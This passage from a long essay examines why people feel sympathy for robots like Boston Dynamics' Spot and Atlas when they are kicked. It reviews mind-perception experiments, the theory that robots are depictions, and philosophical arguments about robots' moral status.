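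*Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a later and much larger study, did not find the original preference. Its 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies and included 567 in the analysis. When the characters pushed a climber, 49.34% of the babies chose the helper. When they pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed from chance.

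This is far stronger evidence than any of the small studies. Babies may still see the climber as struggling without preferring either of the other two characters. But the evidence weakens the argument in *Why We Sympathize with Robots, According to a Psychologist*, where Williams used the 2007 result to explain why people feel bad for Boston Dynamics' kicked robots. Even if that result had held up, a baby's choice between two wooden shapes would tell us little about why an adult pities Atlas.

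A kicked robot supplies most of the cues that these studies used:

| Cue | Does a robot recovering from a kick supply it? |
|---|---|
| Movement with no visible outside cause | Not in the first lurch, but yes in the steps that follow |
| Changes of speed and direction | Yes, often several within a second or two |
| Movement against gravity | Yes, when it straightens up or gets up off the floor |
| Limbs that move as an animal's do | Largely, because it has to catch its weight in a similar way |
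| Different routes to the same end | Yes, if the video shows different kicks |
| An opponent | Yes, the person who kicks or shoves it |
| Eyes fixed on a goal | No, because neither Spot nor Atlas has a face with a gaze to follow |

A puppet can look alive too. Darling's *The Power of Movement* describes a moving stick that people said was bowing or "purring happily". Only two of the 30 participants described its movements in technical terms, and at least ten said it was dancing. The participants were right that there was a mind behind the movements, but it was the operator's, since the researchers, John Harris and Ehud Sharlin, were controlling the stick remotely.

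### Three reasons to see a mind

Movement can't fully explain why a machine looks alive, because the same machine seems more alive to some people than to others. In "On Seeing Human" (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise.

The first, *elicited agent knowledge*, is how readily a thing brings to mind what we know about people, starting with ourselves. Almost everyone has tripped, so seeing a machine fling out a leg recalls a familiar experience. Someone who has spent a year tuning a balance controller may think of joint torques first.

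*Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict what is around us. Treating a thing as though it had intentions is often the quickest way to guess what it will do next, so we would expect people to do it more when a thing is hard to predict. In experiments published in 2010, Waytz and colleagues found that people attributed more of a mind to gadgets they believed were unpredictable. A robot's next move is easy to predict when it is walking steadily down a corridor, and much harder to predict after a kick.

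The remaining factor, *sociality motivation*, is the wish for company. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. If this applies to robots, a lonely person could see more of a mind in Spot than someone else watching the same kick.

The theory explains a good deal, but it can be made to fit opposite results. If people see more mind in an unfamiliar robot than in a familiar one, effectance motivation explains it, because the unfamiliar robot is harder to predict. If they see less, it can be because they know too little about such robots for human comparisons to come to mind. To test the theory on kicked robots, experimenters would have to measure beforehand how predictable and humanlike viewers found each machine.

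### What people attribute to Spot when it stands still

Psychologists usually measure how much mind people attribute to a machine on two scales, agency and experience, which come from a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. People in the survey gave a social robot moderate agency, but about as much experience as a dead person. The two scales are a widely used convention, but other researchers have since proposed models with one, three or five dimensions.

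*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful baseline for Spot because participants didn't see it move. The researchers showed 975 people in the United States a still image and a two-sentence description of each of 13 things, drawn at random from a list of 26. For agency, people rated from 0 to 100 how far each thing could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. For experience, they rated how far it could feel pain and pleasure.

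The 14 AI systems on the list averaged between 22 and 39 for agency, compared with 4 for a rock and 94 for an adult human. Spot scored higher for agency than the Roomba vacuum cleaner and ChatGPT. All the AI systems scored much lower for experience, from 5 for the Roomba to 17 for Jennie, a robotic puppy that responds to touch with facial expressions and sounds. Spot scored significantly lower for experience than Jennie, and its score did not differ significantly from the Roomba's. Without movement, then, people see Spot as somewhat able to pursue goals and almost unable to feel.

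### Spot and Atlas, harmed and unharmed

Kicking a robot might make it seem to have more of a mind. In 2013, Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner reported that people attributed more mind to a corpse, a patient in a vegetative state or a robot when someone deliberately harmed it. They called this effect the *harm-made mind*. The proposed explanation is that we think of a wrong as involving someone who does it and someone who suffers it. When we see a person acting cruelly, we assume there is a victim who can feel it, even if there was little sign of one before.

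Küster and colleagues expected to find the same effect with Boston Dynamics' robots. They recruited 160 people online, and each watched one of five YouTube videos. Four showed Spot or Atlas, either demonstrating an ability or attempting a task while a person interfered, for example by hitting the robot with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba. The viewers then rated the robot on several scales from 1 to 7.

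Harm did not raise mind perception overall. The test for an effect of harm across pain, experience, agency and consciousness gave p = .649, which means that if harm made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this large about 65% of the time. Viewers rated both robots near the bottom of the scale for pain, at 1.75 for Spot and 1.50 for Atlas.

Harm seemed to affect one rating of Spot, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. People who saw the unharmed Spot rated it more conscious than people who saw the harmed one did (p = .006). The unharmed Spot was also rated more conscious than the unharmed Atlas.

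The choice of videos may explain this. The "unharmed" Spot was opening a door, which few people expect of a machine shaped like a dog. Küster and colleagues suggest that this human-like ability raised the ratings, and they conclude that what a robot does affects mind perception more than how it looks. But each combination of robot and treatment had only one video, so the two Spot videos differed in more than harm. The harm could even have made Spot seem more conscious, but by less than opening the door did.

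The study could also have missed an effect of harm. Küster and colleagues calculated that 160 people gave them an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. But the comparison of harmed and unharmed robots left out the people who saw the Roomba, so it included only about 129 people, judging by the published statistics. That lowers the chance to about 80%, and the chance of detecting a small effect is lower still.

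The result doesn't refute the harm-made mind, because the theory depends on deliberate wrongdoing and a viewer may see an engineer with a hockey stick as running a test. Küster and colleagues point out that the harm in their videos had a clear purpose. The effect might have appeared if a stranger had beaten up Atlas in a car park.

Harm increased moral concern for Atlas, although viewers didn't see more mind in it. They rated whether the robot should be treated with compassion and fairness and whether it deserved protection from harm, and the harmed Atlas received higher ratings than the unharmed Atlas (p = .002) and the harmed Spot (p = .006). Harm made no significant difference to concern for Spot. One possible reason for the increase with Atlas is that people have little occasion to think about protecting a robot while it demonstrates its abilities.

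Spot's higher ratings also complicate the idea that people see more mind in things that look more human. Averaged over the harmed and unharmed videos, Spot scored 3.76 for agency and 2.06 for experience, compared with 3.09 and 1.57 for Atlas. Epley and colleagues' theory can explain this if Spot reminded viewers of dogs, which people readily credit with emotions and personality. The same resemblance might explain why viewers of Spot associated robots with the most discomfort, if people find a machine that is nearly a dog unsettling to watch.

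### Anger on behalf of a robot

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* measured viewers' emotions instead of the mind they saw in the robot. Each of 201 people watched a video of about 35 seconds in which someone mistreated a six-legged "spider", a two-legged robot or a Unitree robot. These were their average ratings of their own anger and guilt:

| Robot | Treatment | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | A person breaks its legs one by one | 3.04 | 2.70 |
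| Two-legged robot | People kick and push it, and it falls repeatedly | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Unitree robot | People strike, shove and taunt it | 4.12 | 3.15 |

The spider made people significantly less angry than either of the others. The paper's text reports the same pattern for guilt, but its detailed comparisons support only the difference between the spider and the two-legged robot.

The paper attributes the differences to how human the robots looked, but the treatment also differed. The spider arguably took the worst damage yet aroused the least anger, so damage alone can't explain the ratings. Taking a machine's legs off may look like dismantling it, while kicking and taunting are things people do to each other. One viewer of the two-legged robot "imagined a small child being bullied", whereas a viewer of the spider video thought the people were checking whether the robot adapted to shorter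 legs. The study also had no unharmed robots for comparison, so it can't show how much of the anger came from the abuse.

The Unitree robot's shape is also unclear. The paper's methods section describes it as fully humanoid, with an expressive face, but the results section calls it "animal-like" and "four-legged". Viewers' comments support both descriptions, since one compared the treatment to torturing an animal and another mentioned a mechanical object that "resembles a human". Viewers rated this robot the most human of the three, which fits a humanoid better. If it was humanoid, the paper can't use an animal shape to support its conclusion that the robot aroused the kind of sympathy people feel for animals.

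Software also counted brief angry expressions on the viewers' faces through their webcams. The average per viewer was 0.42 for the two-legged robot, 0.06 for the Unitree robot and 0.01 for the spider. An average of 0.42 means that more than half of the people who watched the two-legged robot showed no such expression. The facial data are therefore weaker evidence of outrage than the questionnaires, though people may also overstate their anger when asked.

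### Earlier experiments, and a robot that cries

Laboratory studies had already given conflicting results. In the 2000s, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter instructs people to give someone electric shocks. People were more willing to harm a robot than a human. This counted against the "media equation", a theory that people treat machines socially much as they treat other people.

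Later studies measured sympathy more directly. In 2013, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, and another of someone treating it in a friendly way. The torture video produced more physiological arousal, and viewers expressed concern for the robot. In 2015, Yutaka Suzuki and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to record brain activity while people looked at pictures of human and robot hands in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger. The responses to the two kinds of hand were similar. These findings are compatible with Bartneck's, because a person can wince at a picture of a cut robot hand and still obey an instruction to shock a robot.

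More recently, Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, kept the mistreatment the same and changed the robot's response. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes an experiment in which people could either do a boring task or give a robot a hard shake. Most had no problem shaking the robot when it stayed silent, but they chose the boring task when it made pitiful sounds.

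That comparison isolates the effect of a distress signal better than the video studies do, because the robot and the shaking stayed the same. But the signal was a cry, and we can't assume that a stagger affects people the same way.

### Separating the recovery from the kick

Neither Küster and colleagues nor *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* isolates the effect of balance recovery. Küster and colleagues compared videos of Spot and Atlas being harmed or left unharmed, but the robots were also doing different things in the two sets of videos. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, the two-legged robot kept falling over, so viewers saw it fail to recover its balance. The anger they reported may have had little to do with whether the robot seemed to want to stay upright.

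A simulated robot would allow a better experiment, because an animator could change one thing at a time. In one version, a man shoves the robot and it steps and recovers. In another, he shoves it just as hard and it topples without any correction. Two more versions replace the man with a swinging sandbag. If recovery makes the robot look as though it wants to stay up, viewers should say it wants to more often when it steps than when it topples, even when a sandbag hits it. If the robot looks afraid mainly because someone is attacking it, replacing the man with a sandbag should make it look less afraid, however well it recovers. The animator could then give the same movements to a plain box with legs to test how much the robot's shape matters.

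The questions would also have to be more specific. Küster and colleagues included fear in their experience scale, but averaged it with six other items, among them hunger and having a personality. If a kick had raised perceived fear by one point out of seven and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by only about 0.14 points. Individual ratings of experience typically varied by about a point around the average, so a study of this size would probably have missed the change.

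The agency scale has a similar problem, because it combines planning, memory, communication and telling right from wrong. A viewer might be certain that Spot is trying to stay on its feet but also that it can do none of these things. She would give it a low agency score, which would hardly reflect her impression that it was trying.

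## Belief and pretence: whether viewers think the robot feels

A viewer who says "poor Spot" may not think that Spot feels anything. Most experiments on sympathy for robots measured how strongly people reacted, which doesn't show whether they believed the robot had feelings.

### Four ways to say "poor Spot"

The viewer may *believe* that the kick hurt or frightened the robot. If Spot feels nothing, she is mistaken.

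A viewer may wince when a robot is kicked even though she believes that it feels nothing. In "Alief and Belief" (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler described a similar reaction in visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon, who tremble although they are sure that the glass will hold. She called the state behind such a reaction an *alief*, which is automatic and can conflict with what a person believes.

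A viewer may be *pretending*. The philosopher Kendall Walton discussed a children's game in which tree stumps count as bears, so a child who comes across a stump runs away. The viewer can likewise go along with the idea that the robot Spot is a dog, and feel sorry for the dog.

Or she may be *speaking loosely*, like a driver who says "poor old thing" about a car that struggles up a hill. In that case she means only that Spot had trouble staying up.

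A viewer can do several of these at once, or begin with one and drift into another. They should still lead to different answers and different behaviour:

| The viewer is | Asked whether the kick really hurt, she answers | What else we would expect | After learning how the balance controller works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing | Yes, or perhaps | She worries about kicks that nobody films | Her pity fades if the explanation convinces her |
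| Reacting against belief | No | She winces at the stagger but doesn't mind if the robot spends the night in a freezing van | She still winces |
| Pretending | No, or "the dog felt it" | She can add to the story or drop it | Little changes, because she already knew it was a machine |
| Speaking loosely | No, and the question may surprise her | She feels little and will happily say "it nearly fell" instead | Nothing changes |

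A racing heart doesn't show that a viewer believes the robot feels, since people's hearts also race at films. Asking viewers is better, but some may be embarrassed to admit the belief. An experimenter could therefore let them give up part of their payment to prevent another kick. If the kick would happen out of sight, someone who believed that kicks hurt Spot should still pay to prevent it, but someone who merely hated watching would have no reason to.

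### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people engage in a kind of pretence when they interact with social robots. They ask why people greet and chat with robots they know are machines, and propose that people see a social robot as a *depiction* of a creature, as they do a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think about a piece of Carrara marble, a statue, or the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. Clark and Fischer call these the *base scene*, the *depiction proper* and the *scene depicted*. Their parts correspond, so a lump of the marble serves as the statue's hand, which represents David's hand.

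When a man kicks a robot, the base scene is a machine pushed sideways by his foot. The depiction proper consists of the features that a viewer treats as standing for something, such as the four legs and the quick sidesteps, but not the bolts. The scene depicted is a kicked dog struggling to stay on its feet. On this account, the viewer pities the depicted dog and can wonder a moment later how long the robot's battery lasts.

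Fiction shows that people can have strong feelings about events they know aren't real. Theatregoers are horrified when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but they don't call an ambulance for the actor. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which 150 women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*. About a fifth of them cried over a character they presumably knew was fictional.

People also switch quickly between treating a robot as a character and treating it as a machine. A serving robot called Smooth offered water to three Danes and said "Cheers!" One of them lifted her glass and replied "Cheers", then spoke to her friends in Danish, a language the robot hadn't used. That would have been very impolite in front of a person. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo wrote on a forum about its moods, and one counted it as part of the family, yet 75% of the postings included words such as "battery"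 or "computer".

Clark and Fischer also use their theory to explain an odd result from 2012. Ninety children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that it had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that "Robovie" meant the character in the question about feelings and the machine in the question about selling. But a child who believed that the machine itself had feelings could give both answers too, since people sell animals that they believe have feelings. When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% wouldn't commit to yes or no, and one called it "half living, half not". They may have been thinking of both the character and the machine, as the theory implies, or they may have been unsure whether the robot itself was alive.

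Not everyone returns a robot's greeting. Almost all the children returned Robovie's, compared with 78% of the people whom Smooth greeted in a Danish concert hall and 40% of those whom a robotic wheelchair greeted in a laboratory. Clark and Fischer take such differences as evidence that social responses to machines aren't simply automatic. But the robots and settings differed too, so the figures don't measure how willing people are to pretend.

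### Whether a robot under test depicts anyone

Clark and Fischer's theory is about robots designed for social interaction. Someone who draws a circle has to let others know whether it is a bicycle wheel or an earring. Similarly, the makers of a social robot give it a name and a role, and the audience tries to work out what they meant the robot to represent.

Boston Dynamics gave Spot a dog's name, but Spot has legs so that it can walk, and the engineers kicked it to test its balance. Nobody designed its stagger to represent a dog's. The company's assurance that its testing did SpotMini no harm also discourages viewers from imagining a suffering animal. A robot under test therefore probably depicts nobody by Clark and Fischer's definition. The entertainment robot that acts shy at its operator's command depicts a shy creature, because its makers want visitors to imagine one.

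Viewers can still pretend when the robot is not a depiction. Nobody made the tree stumps to represent bears, but the children pretend that they are bears. A viewer can likewise pretend that Spot is a frightened dog, largely regardless of what Boston Dynamics intended. She could still pity Spot while fully aware that it is a machine, and this is the part of Clark and Fischer's theory that matters most for the kicked robot.

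In a commentary published with Clark and Fischer's article, Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman raise a related problem about driverless cars. A pedestrian at a crossing may wonder whether the car has seen her and intends to stop. If the car is a depiction, it might depict a human driver, an ordinary car with a driver in it, or a driverless car, and it is hard to say which. Ziemke and Thellman think it simpler to say that she attributes mental states to the car itself.

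Their point applies well to the claim that Spot is trying to stay up. A viewer who says this may be talking about the machine itself, and on several accounts of goals she would be right. But she may be pretending when she says that Spot is scared, so we need to ask separately whether she believes in the goal and whether she believes in the fear.

### Real agents or characters

Other commentators argue that people treat robots as real agents. Alexander Eng, Yam Kai Chi and Kurt Gray compare robots to actors playing werewolves in a haunted house. Visitors laugh if asked beforehand whether the werewolves are real, but scream and run when one chases them down a dark corridor. Eng and his colleagues conclude that once something is physically present and moving, the idea that it is a depiction matters very little.

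The example is better evidence for an alief than for a belief. The visitors would also laugh at the question afterwards, so they don't seem to have changed their minds about werewolves in the corridor. The example also depends on the visitors being physically present, whereas most of the people who pitied Spot were watching a screen.

Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar argue that if pity for robots were like our feelings about fiction, it should rarely make anyone act, just as fear of a film monster doesn't make us run out of the cinema. Clark and Fischer had imagined a woman who rushes to help a man hit by a forklift, but takes her time if it hits Honda's humanoid robot Asimo. Blatter and Weber-Guskar reply that this is a conjecture, and that real people have refused to hit robots. Soldiers have risked their lives to save the robots they worked with, and have held a funeral for a mine-disposal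 robot.

They don't think this refutes the theory. People may distinguish the machine from the character in their thoughts but not in their emotions, particularly when the robot is in the room. Soldiers may also have practical reasons to save a machine that finds mines for them. The videos can't settle the matter, because a person watching on YouTube couldn't stop the kick even if she were certain it hurt.

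Yochanan Bigman, Nicholas Surdel and Melissa Ferguson prefer a simpler explanation, that people attribute traits to robots through the same mental processes they use to attribute traits to one another. These judgements vary from person to person and can change during a conversation, which would explain why only some of the Danes talked to Smooth. They admit that their account may not explain why people sometimes seem to suspend disbelief knowingly. Nathan Caruana and Emily Cross add that people can see who controls a puppet from its strings or a nearby ventriloquist, but robots have no such visible sign. Many people may therefore think a robot is acting by itself even when someone is operating it.

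Clark and Fischer reply that a depiction should produce real emotions. Clark sometimes yells "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. They argue against anthropomorphism by saying that a driver who scolds a car that won't start is acting alone, because the car takes no part in the exchange. People who talk to the robot Smooth, by contrast, coordinate with the character it depicts and interpret it as they think its makers intended.

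This reply may work for Smooth, but it groups Spot with the car. Spot doesn't address anyone in the kicking video, and viewers who pity it are hardly trying to work out what Boston Dynamics wanted them to imagine. Anthropomorphism therefore seems to be a better explanation of why viewers say "poor Spot", though they may or may not believe what they say.

Clark and Fischer also argue that saying people see robots "as" real agents implies that the robots only look like real agents, and so concedes that they are depictions. But people can see a depiction without understanding it as one, as when someone mistakes a waxwork for a real person and asks it for directions. The important question is how viewers understand the robot, which can only be answered by experiments. Another commentator, Christoph Bartneck, points out that no experiment had yet shown the theory to do better than its rivals.

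### How common the false belief is

Many writers on robots say that people readily come to believe, at least subconsciously, that lifelike machines have feelings. Their evidence is mostly what people say and do. In one often-repeated story, an American colonel stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot that was losing its legs one by one, because he found the test inhumane. These writers also cite people's sympathy for kicked robots.

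Such behaviour is compatible with any of the four attitudes, and philosophers have given reasons to doubt that belief is the usual one. Heider and Simmel's students described a triangle as aggressive, but hardly anyone would conclude that they thought triangles had feelings. If the same mental process leads people to call Spot frightened, that process can't be enough to make them believe Spot feels fear. Defenders of the common view can answer that Spot is much more lifelike than a triangle, but they then need evidence that the extra likeness makes people believe it has feelings, rather than only react more strongly.

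Defenders of the projection view often compare robots with animals, and say that we project human feelings onto both. This assumes that people first learn what fear is from other people and then extend the idea to animals. But a child may learn it both from her brother and from a cat hiding under the bed during a thunderstorm. If so, she isn't projecting a human feeling onto the cat, and her response to it is a poor model for how people could form false beliefs about robots.

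Fiction seems a closer comparison. A man who cries at a film may laugh at himself when his friends tease him. He has become less absorbed in the film, but he hasn't changed his mind about whether the heroine existed.

The remaining suggestion is that the belief is subconscious. People do sometimes have beliefs they would sincerely deny, but a belief normally affects more than one kind of behaviour. If a viewer subconsciously believed that kicks hurt Spot, we might expect her to be uneasy even about tests she never sees. A wince at the video doesn't by itself show that she is uneasy about those.

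In 2019, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle reported that people explain the actions of robots and humans with much the same concepts, including beliefs and desires. These explanations also leave open whether people think the robot feels. Someone can say "It stepped left because it wanted to stay up" as a short, useful explanation without supposing that Spot would mind falling.

Asking people more directly gets mixed results. The adults who rated Boston Dynamics' robots after watching the videos put the robots' capacity for pain near the bottom of the scale, which suggests that few of them believed the kicks hurt. But in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, about one in five American adults thought that some existing AI system was sentient. The survey asked about AI in general, and many respondents may have been thinking of chatbots. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an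 engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient.

These cases count against the bolder argument that people find the idea of a feeling machine so senseless that they could hardly believe it even for a moment. But the beliefs in these cases are about chatbots rather than Spot, so the low ratings for pain are a better guide to what viewers of the kicking videos thought.

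### Debunking the impression

Some people dismiss the robot's apparent struggle by explaining why viewers see it. The argument runs:

1. People would have the impression that the robot was struggling and afraid whether or not it was.
2. An impression that people would have either way is no evidence that it is correct.
3. So their impression is no evidence that the robot is struggling or afraid.
4. So the robot is neither struggling nor afraid.

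Step 4 doesn't follow. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but there may still be a fire when it rings. If the first two premises are true, viewers should set their impression aside and look for other evidence.

Premise 1 is also much more plausible for fear than for trying to stay up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of machines that correct their balance by feedback look as though they are trying to stay upright, and that 30% of things without feedback do, such as roly-poly toys and marionettes. A viewer who begins at even odds and has this impression should then give feedback a probability of

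0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75

Viewers' impression that a robot is afraid is much weaker evidence than their impression that it is trying to do something. The cues that make a robot seem to be trying, such as reaching the same end by different routes, are also marks of goal-directed behaviour. But a staggering thing probably looks frightened almost as often when it isn't afraid as when it is, so neither the robot's recovery nor the viewers' impression is much evidence of fear. A man with a hockey stick also makes a robot look frightened, but his presence doesn't show what is going on inside it.

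The case that the robot has a goal doesn't depend on viewers' impressions, so explaining why they see a struggle doesn't weaken it. Engineers can push the robot a hundred times and record where it ends up, and a person who felt nothing while watching it could read the results.

If applied too broadly, the argument would also discredit our knowledge of one another's feelings, since a good actor can look terrified while calm. But when a person or the dog on the ice looks afraid, we have other reasons to believe the fear is real, and we lack comparable reasons for Spot. That is a better reason to doubt that Spot feels fear than anything psychologists have found about the people who watch it.

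The depiction theory can't establish step 4 either, even if every viewer is pretending. Clark and Fischer hold that a depiction is not what it depicts. In the film *Lassie Come Home* (1943), a dog called Pal played Lassie. Audiences pitied Lassie, who didn't exist, but Pal was a real dog who could feel pain. Similarly, a robot that depicts a frightened dog isn't that dog, but whether the robot itself feels anything is a separate question, as it is for the puppet objection.

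### Minds that people miss

People also fail to see minds that are there. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors thought babies were too immature to feel pain. In 2024, researchers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 241 patients with brain injuries who showed no visible response to spoken commands. When the team asked them to imagine actions such as opening and closing a hand, brain recordings showed that 60 of them, about a quarter, were following the instructions.

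Viewers could conceivably make a similar mistake about machines. They respond to legs, sudden movements and an attacker. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor supplies few of these cues, so if it ever had feelings, a fault that was bad for it might look like an ordinary stoppage. Training could also hide signs of feeling. Xu and colleagues' G1 looks composed as it falls because its training penalised hard impacts, and the same training could make a robot look composed even if falling felt terrible to it.

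The feeling that a robot is "just a machine" needs the same scrutiny as the feeling that it is frightened. Adleberg's argument about mechanisms suggests that engineers who understand a controller in detail may have that feeling whether or not the robot is sentient. By premise 2, it would then be no evidence that the robot lacks feelings. An engineer who doubts that Spot feels anything has a stronger argument if she points out that nothing in its published design would let it sense an injury, guard it or learn from it.

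## Moral consideration: whether it is wrong to kick the robot

Noel Sharkey told CNN that kicking Spot could be unethical only if Spot could feel pain. If he is right, kicking Spot almost certainly doesn't wrong it, because there is little evidence that it feels anything. But some philosophers think a robot's behaviour could be reason enough to treat it as though it could feel. Others think kicking a robot can be wrong even if the robot feels nothing, because of how the kick affects the kicker, what it shows about him, or what the robot means to people.

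### If it acts like a dog

A thing has *moral status* if there are moral limits on how we may treat it, whatever its owner would like. A dog has moral status and a football doesn't. John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), defends a view he calls *ethical behaviourism*:

1. If a robot is roughly "performatively equivalent" to a being that most people agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status.
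2. Robots can be roughly performatively equivalent to such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots moral status.

A robot is performatively equivalent to a dog if it consistently behaves as a dog does in the ways that matter. Danaher accepts that the capacity to feel may be what gives a dog its moral status, and he doesn't claim that pain is only behaviour. He argues that because nobody can observe another creature's feelings, we have to infer them from what it does, so we should draw the same conclusion about a robot that behaves the same way.

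This directly opposes the puppet objection. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller had argued that as long as a robot's design and programming explain its behaviour, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies, much as Putnam did, that parents may one day choose their children's genes, and that those children would matter no less for having been designed. He doesn't think ownership matters either, since enslaved people were owned and still had full moral status.

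The standard may also be fairly low. Many people think we owe some concern to chickens and mice, whose behaviour is limited, and Danaher thinks it is worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that doesn't. He suggests that robots may soon meet the standard, if they haven't already, though he allows that even the most sophisticated may still fall short.

A robot that only recovers its balance falls well short of qualifying for moral consideration. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you saw him running up and down the street the next day, you would conclude that he had been faking, because the rest of his behaviour doesn't fit his complaint. The robot Spot staggers and then walks on, and it shows none of the markers of pain that biologists look for in animals.

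Balance is also the wrong behaviour to compare, because Danaher's principle covers only behaviour that gives us reason to think we owe the animal something. A dog with an inner-ear disease may fall over whenever it turns its head, and we owe it no less than we owe a dog that can balance. Spot could therefore match a dog's balance without coming any closer to a dog's moral status.

### A robot dog that screams

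Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, considers a robot dog that wags its tail when it sees its owner. When someone kicks it, it screams, looks as if it is in pain and runs away. The robot may feel pain, or its designers may have built it to act as though it did. Smids thinks the second explanation is far more plausible, because nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain and the designers would gain nothing by it. A real dog has no designer who wanted it to scream, and its nervous system and evolutionary history are much like ours. Smids concludes that we should consider how a robot came about and what it is made of, as well as how it behaves.

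He also argues that Danaher can't stay neutral about what gives a being moral status. Suppose a robot looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit, wags its tail like a dog and spins like a cat. No animal behaves like this, but if the robot dog has moral status and this machine has the same processing capacities, the machine has moral status too. To see why, we have to know what the behaviour is a sign of, such as the capacity to feel.

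In *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher concedes that he can't be strictly neutral, but argues that behaviour will be good evidence whichever mental property turns out to matter. He accepts that people also use other evidence, such as brain structure, but considers it less reliable. Scientists learned what parts of the brain do by comparing them with what people say and do. Some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures that most people have, yet behave fairly normally, and Danaher thinks it would be wrong to disregard their moral status.

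Danaher is right that we learned what brains do by observing behaviour, but that knowledge can still correct what behaviour suggests. Doctors learned to read X-rays by checking the shadows against known injuries, and now an X-ray can reveal a fracture in someone who walks without a limp. Similarly, knowing how engineers built a robot can give us good reason to doubt that it feels anything when it screams. The hydrocephalus patients show only that a missing brain structure is weak evidence against feeling when nearly everything else suggests that the person can feel.

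The disagreement is sharpest over the philosopher Henry Shevlin's imagined sea slug, whose pain behaviour comes from mechanisms in its skin and not from a central nervous system. Danaher argues that even here we should judge by the behaviour. Anyone who thinks a headless frog feels nothing when it wipes acid off its back will find this hard to accept.

Smids's argument applies a little differently to Spot, because Spot's apparent distress is a by-product of good balance rather than an imitation of pain. Danaher could agree with Smids about Spot and still disagree about the robot dog that screams.

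### Cruel habits

Immanuel Kant thought that we have no duties to animals themselves, because they are not rational. One of his examples is a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep. According to Kant, the man doesn't wrong the dog, but he does wrong indirectly by damaging his own capacity for kindness, which he owes to other people. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, has raised the same concern about robots. MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* quotes her as telling an audience, "We have to figure out what happens to us if we kick the robots."

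The argument runs:

1. Being cruel to lifelike robots makes people more likely to be cruel to animals or to one another.
2. We have good reason to avoid what makes people crueller.
3. So we have good reason not to be cruel to lifelike robots.

Premise 1 is a causal claim, and the opposite might be true. The same article suggests that hitting robots could give violent people a harmless outlet. Nobody seems to have followed people who kick robots long enough to find out, so most of the evidence comes from studies involving animals and video games.

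Kant's premise has mixed support even for animals. In 1999, Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared 153 people prosecuted for cruelty to animals in Massachusetts with 153 of their neighbours. Those prosecuted were more likely to have a record of violence against people, but also of theft and drug offences. Their cruelty to animals was no more likely to come before the violence than after it. This suggests that some people are prone to many kinds of offence, and gives little support to the idea that they start with animals and move on to people.

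Research on violent video games is just as divided. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes two camps of researchers, each sure of its view and scornful of the other. A 2018 analysis of 24 studies, covering more than 17,000 young people, found that those who played violent games later became slightly more aggressive. A 2019 study of about 1,000 British teenagers found no link between violent games and aggression.

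Sparrow also points out that roboticists can't easily dismiss premise 1. Many of them hope to use robots to teach children, which will work only if what a child does with a robot affects what she does elsewhere. Anyone who recommends robots as an outlet for violence also assumes that using robots affects behaviour. That is a fair point, but even if children can learn good manners from robots, it doesn't follow that adults would learn cruelty from them.

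Even if premise 1 is true, it may not apply to engineers. Surgeons cut people open every week, but we don't expect this to make them more likely to stab someone, because they aren't practising cruelty. An engineer who shoves a robot 50 times to collect data may not be practising it either.

### What the kick says about the kicker

Sparrow's own argument doesn't depend on what the kicker does later. He asks us to imagine a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man is polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Most people would call this racist, even if he never treated a human any worse because of it. Similarly, Sparrow argues, someone who takes pleasure in "torturing" a robot shows that he is cruel, because only a cruel person would enjoy it.

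On this view, the robot's inability to suffer doesn't excuse the kicker. Sparrow compares a person who is cruel to a robot to a would-be murderer whose hopelessly incompetent attempt still shows what he is like. The comparison works best if the kicker believes the robot can feel. If he knows it can't, he isn't trying to hurt anything, and the objection must be that he enjoys imagining he is hurting something.

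The same kick can express different attitudes. An engineer and a bully might kick Spot equally hard, but the engineer hopes it will stay up, while the bully would be pleased to see it suffer. One way to tell them apart is to offer each a machine that delivers the same push. The engineer should welcome it because it would make the test easier to repeat, but the bully would lose the chance to kick the robot himself.

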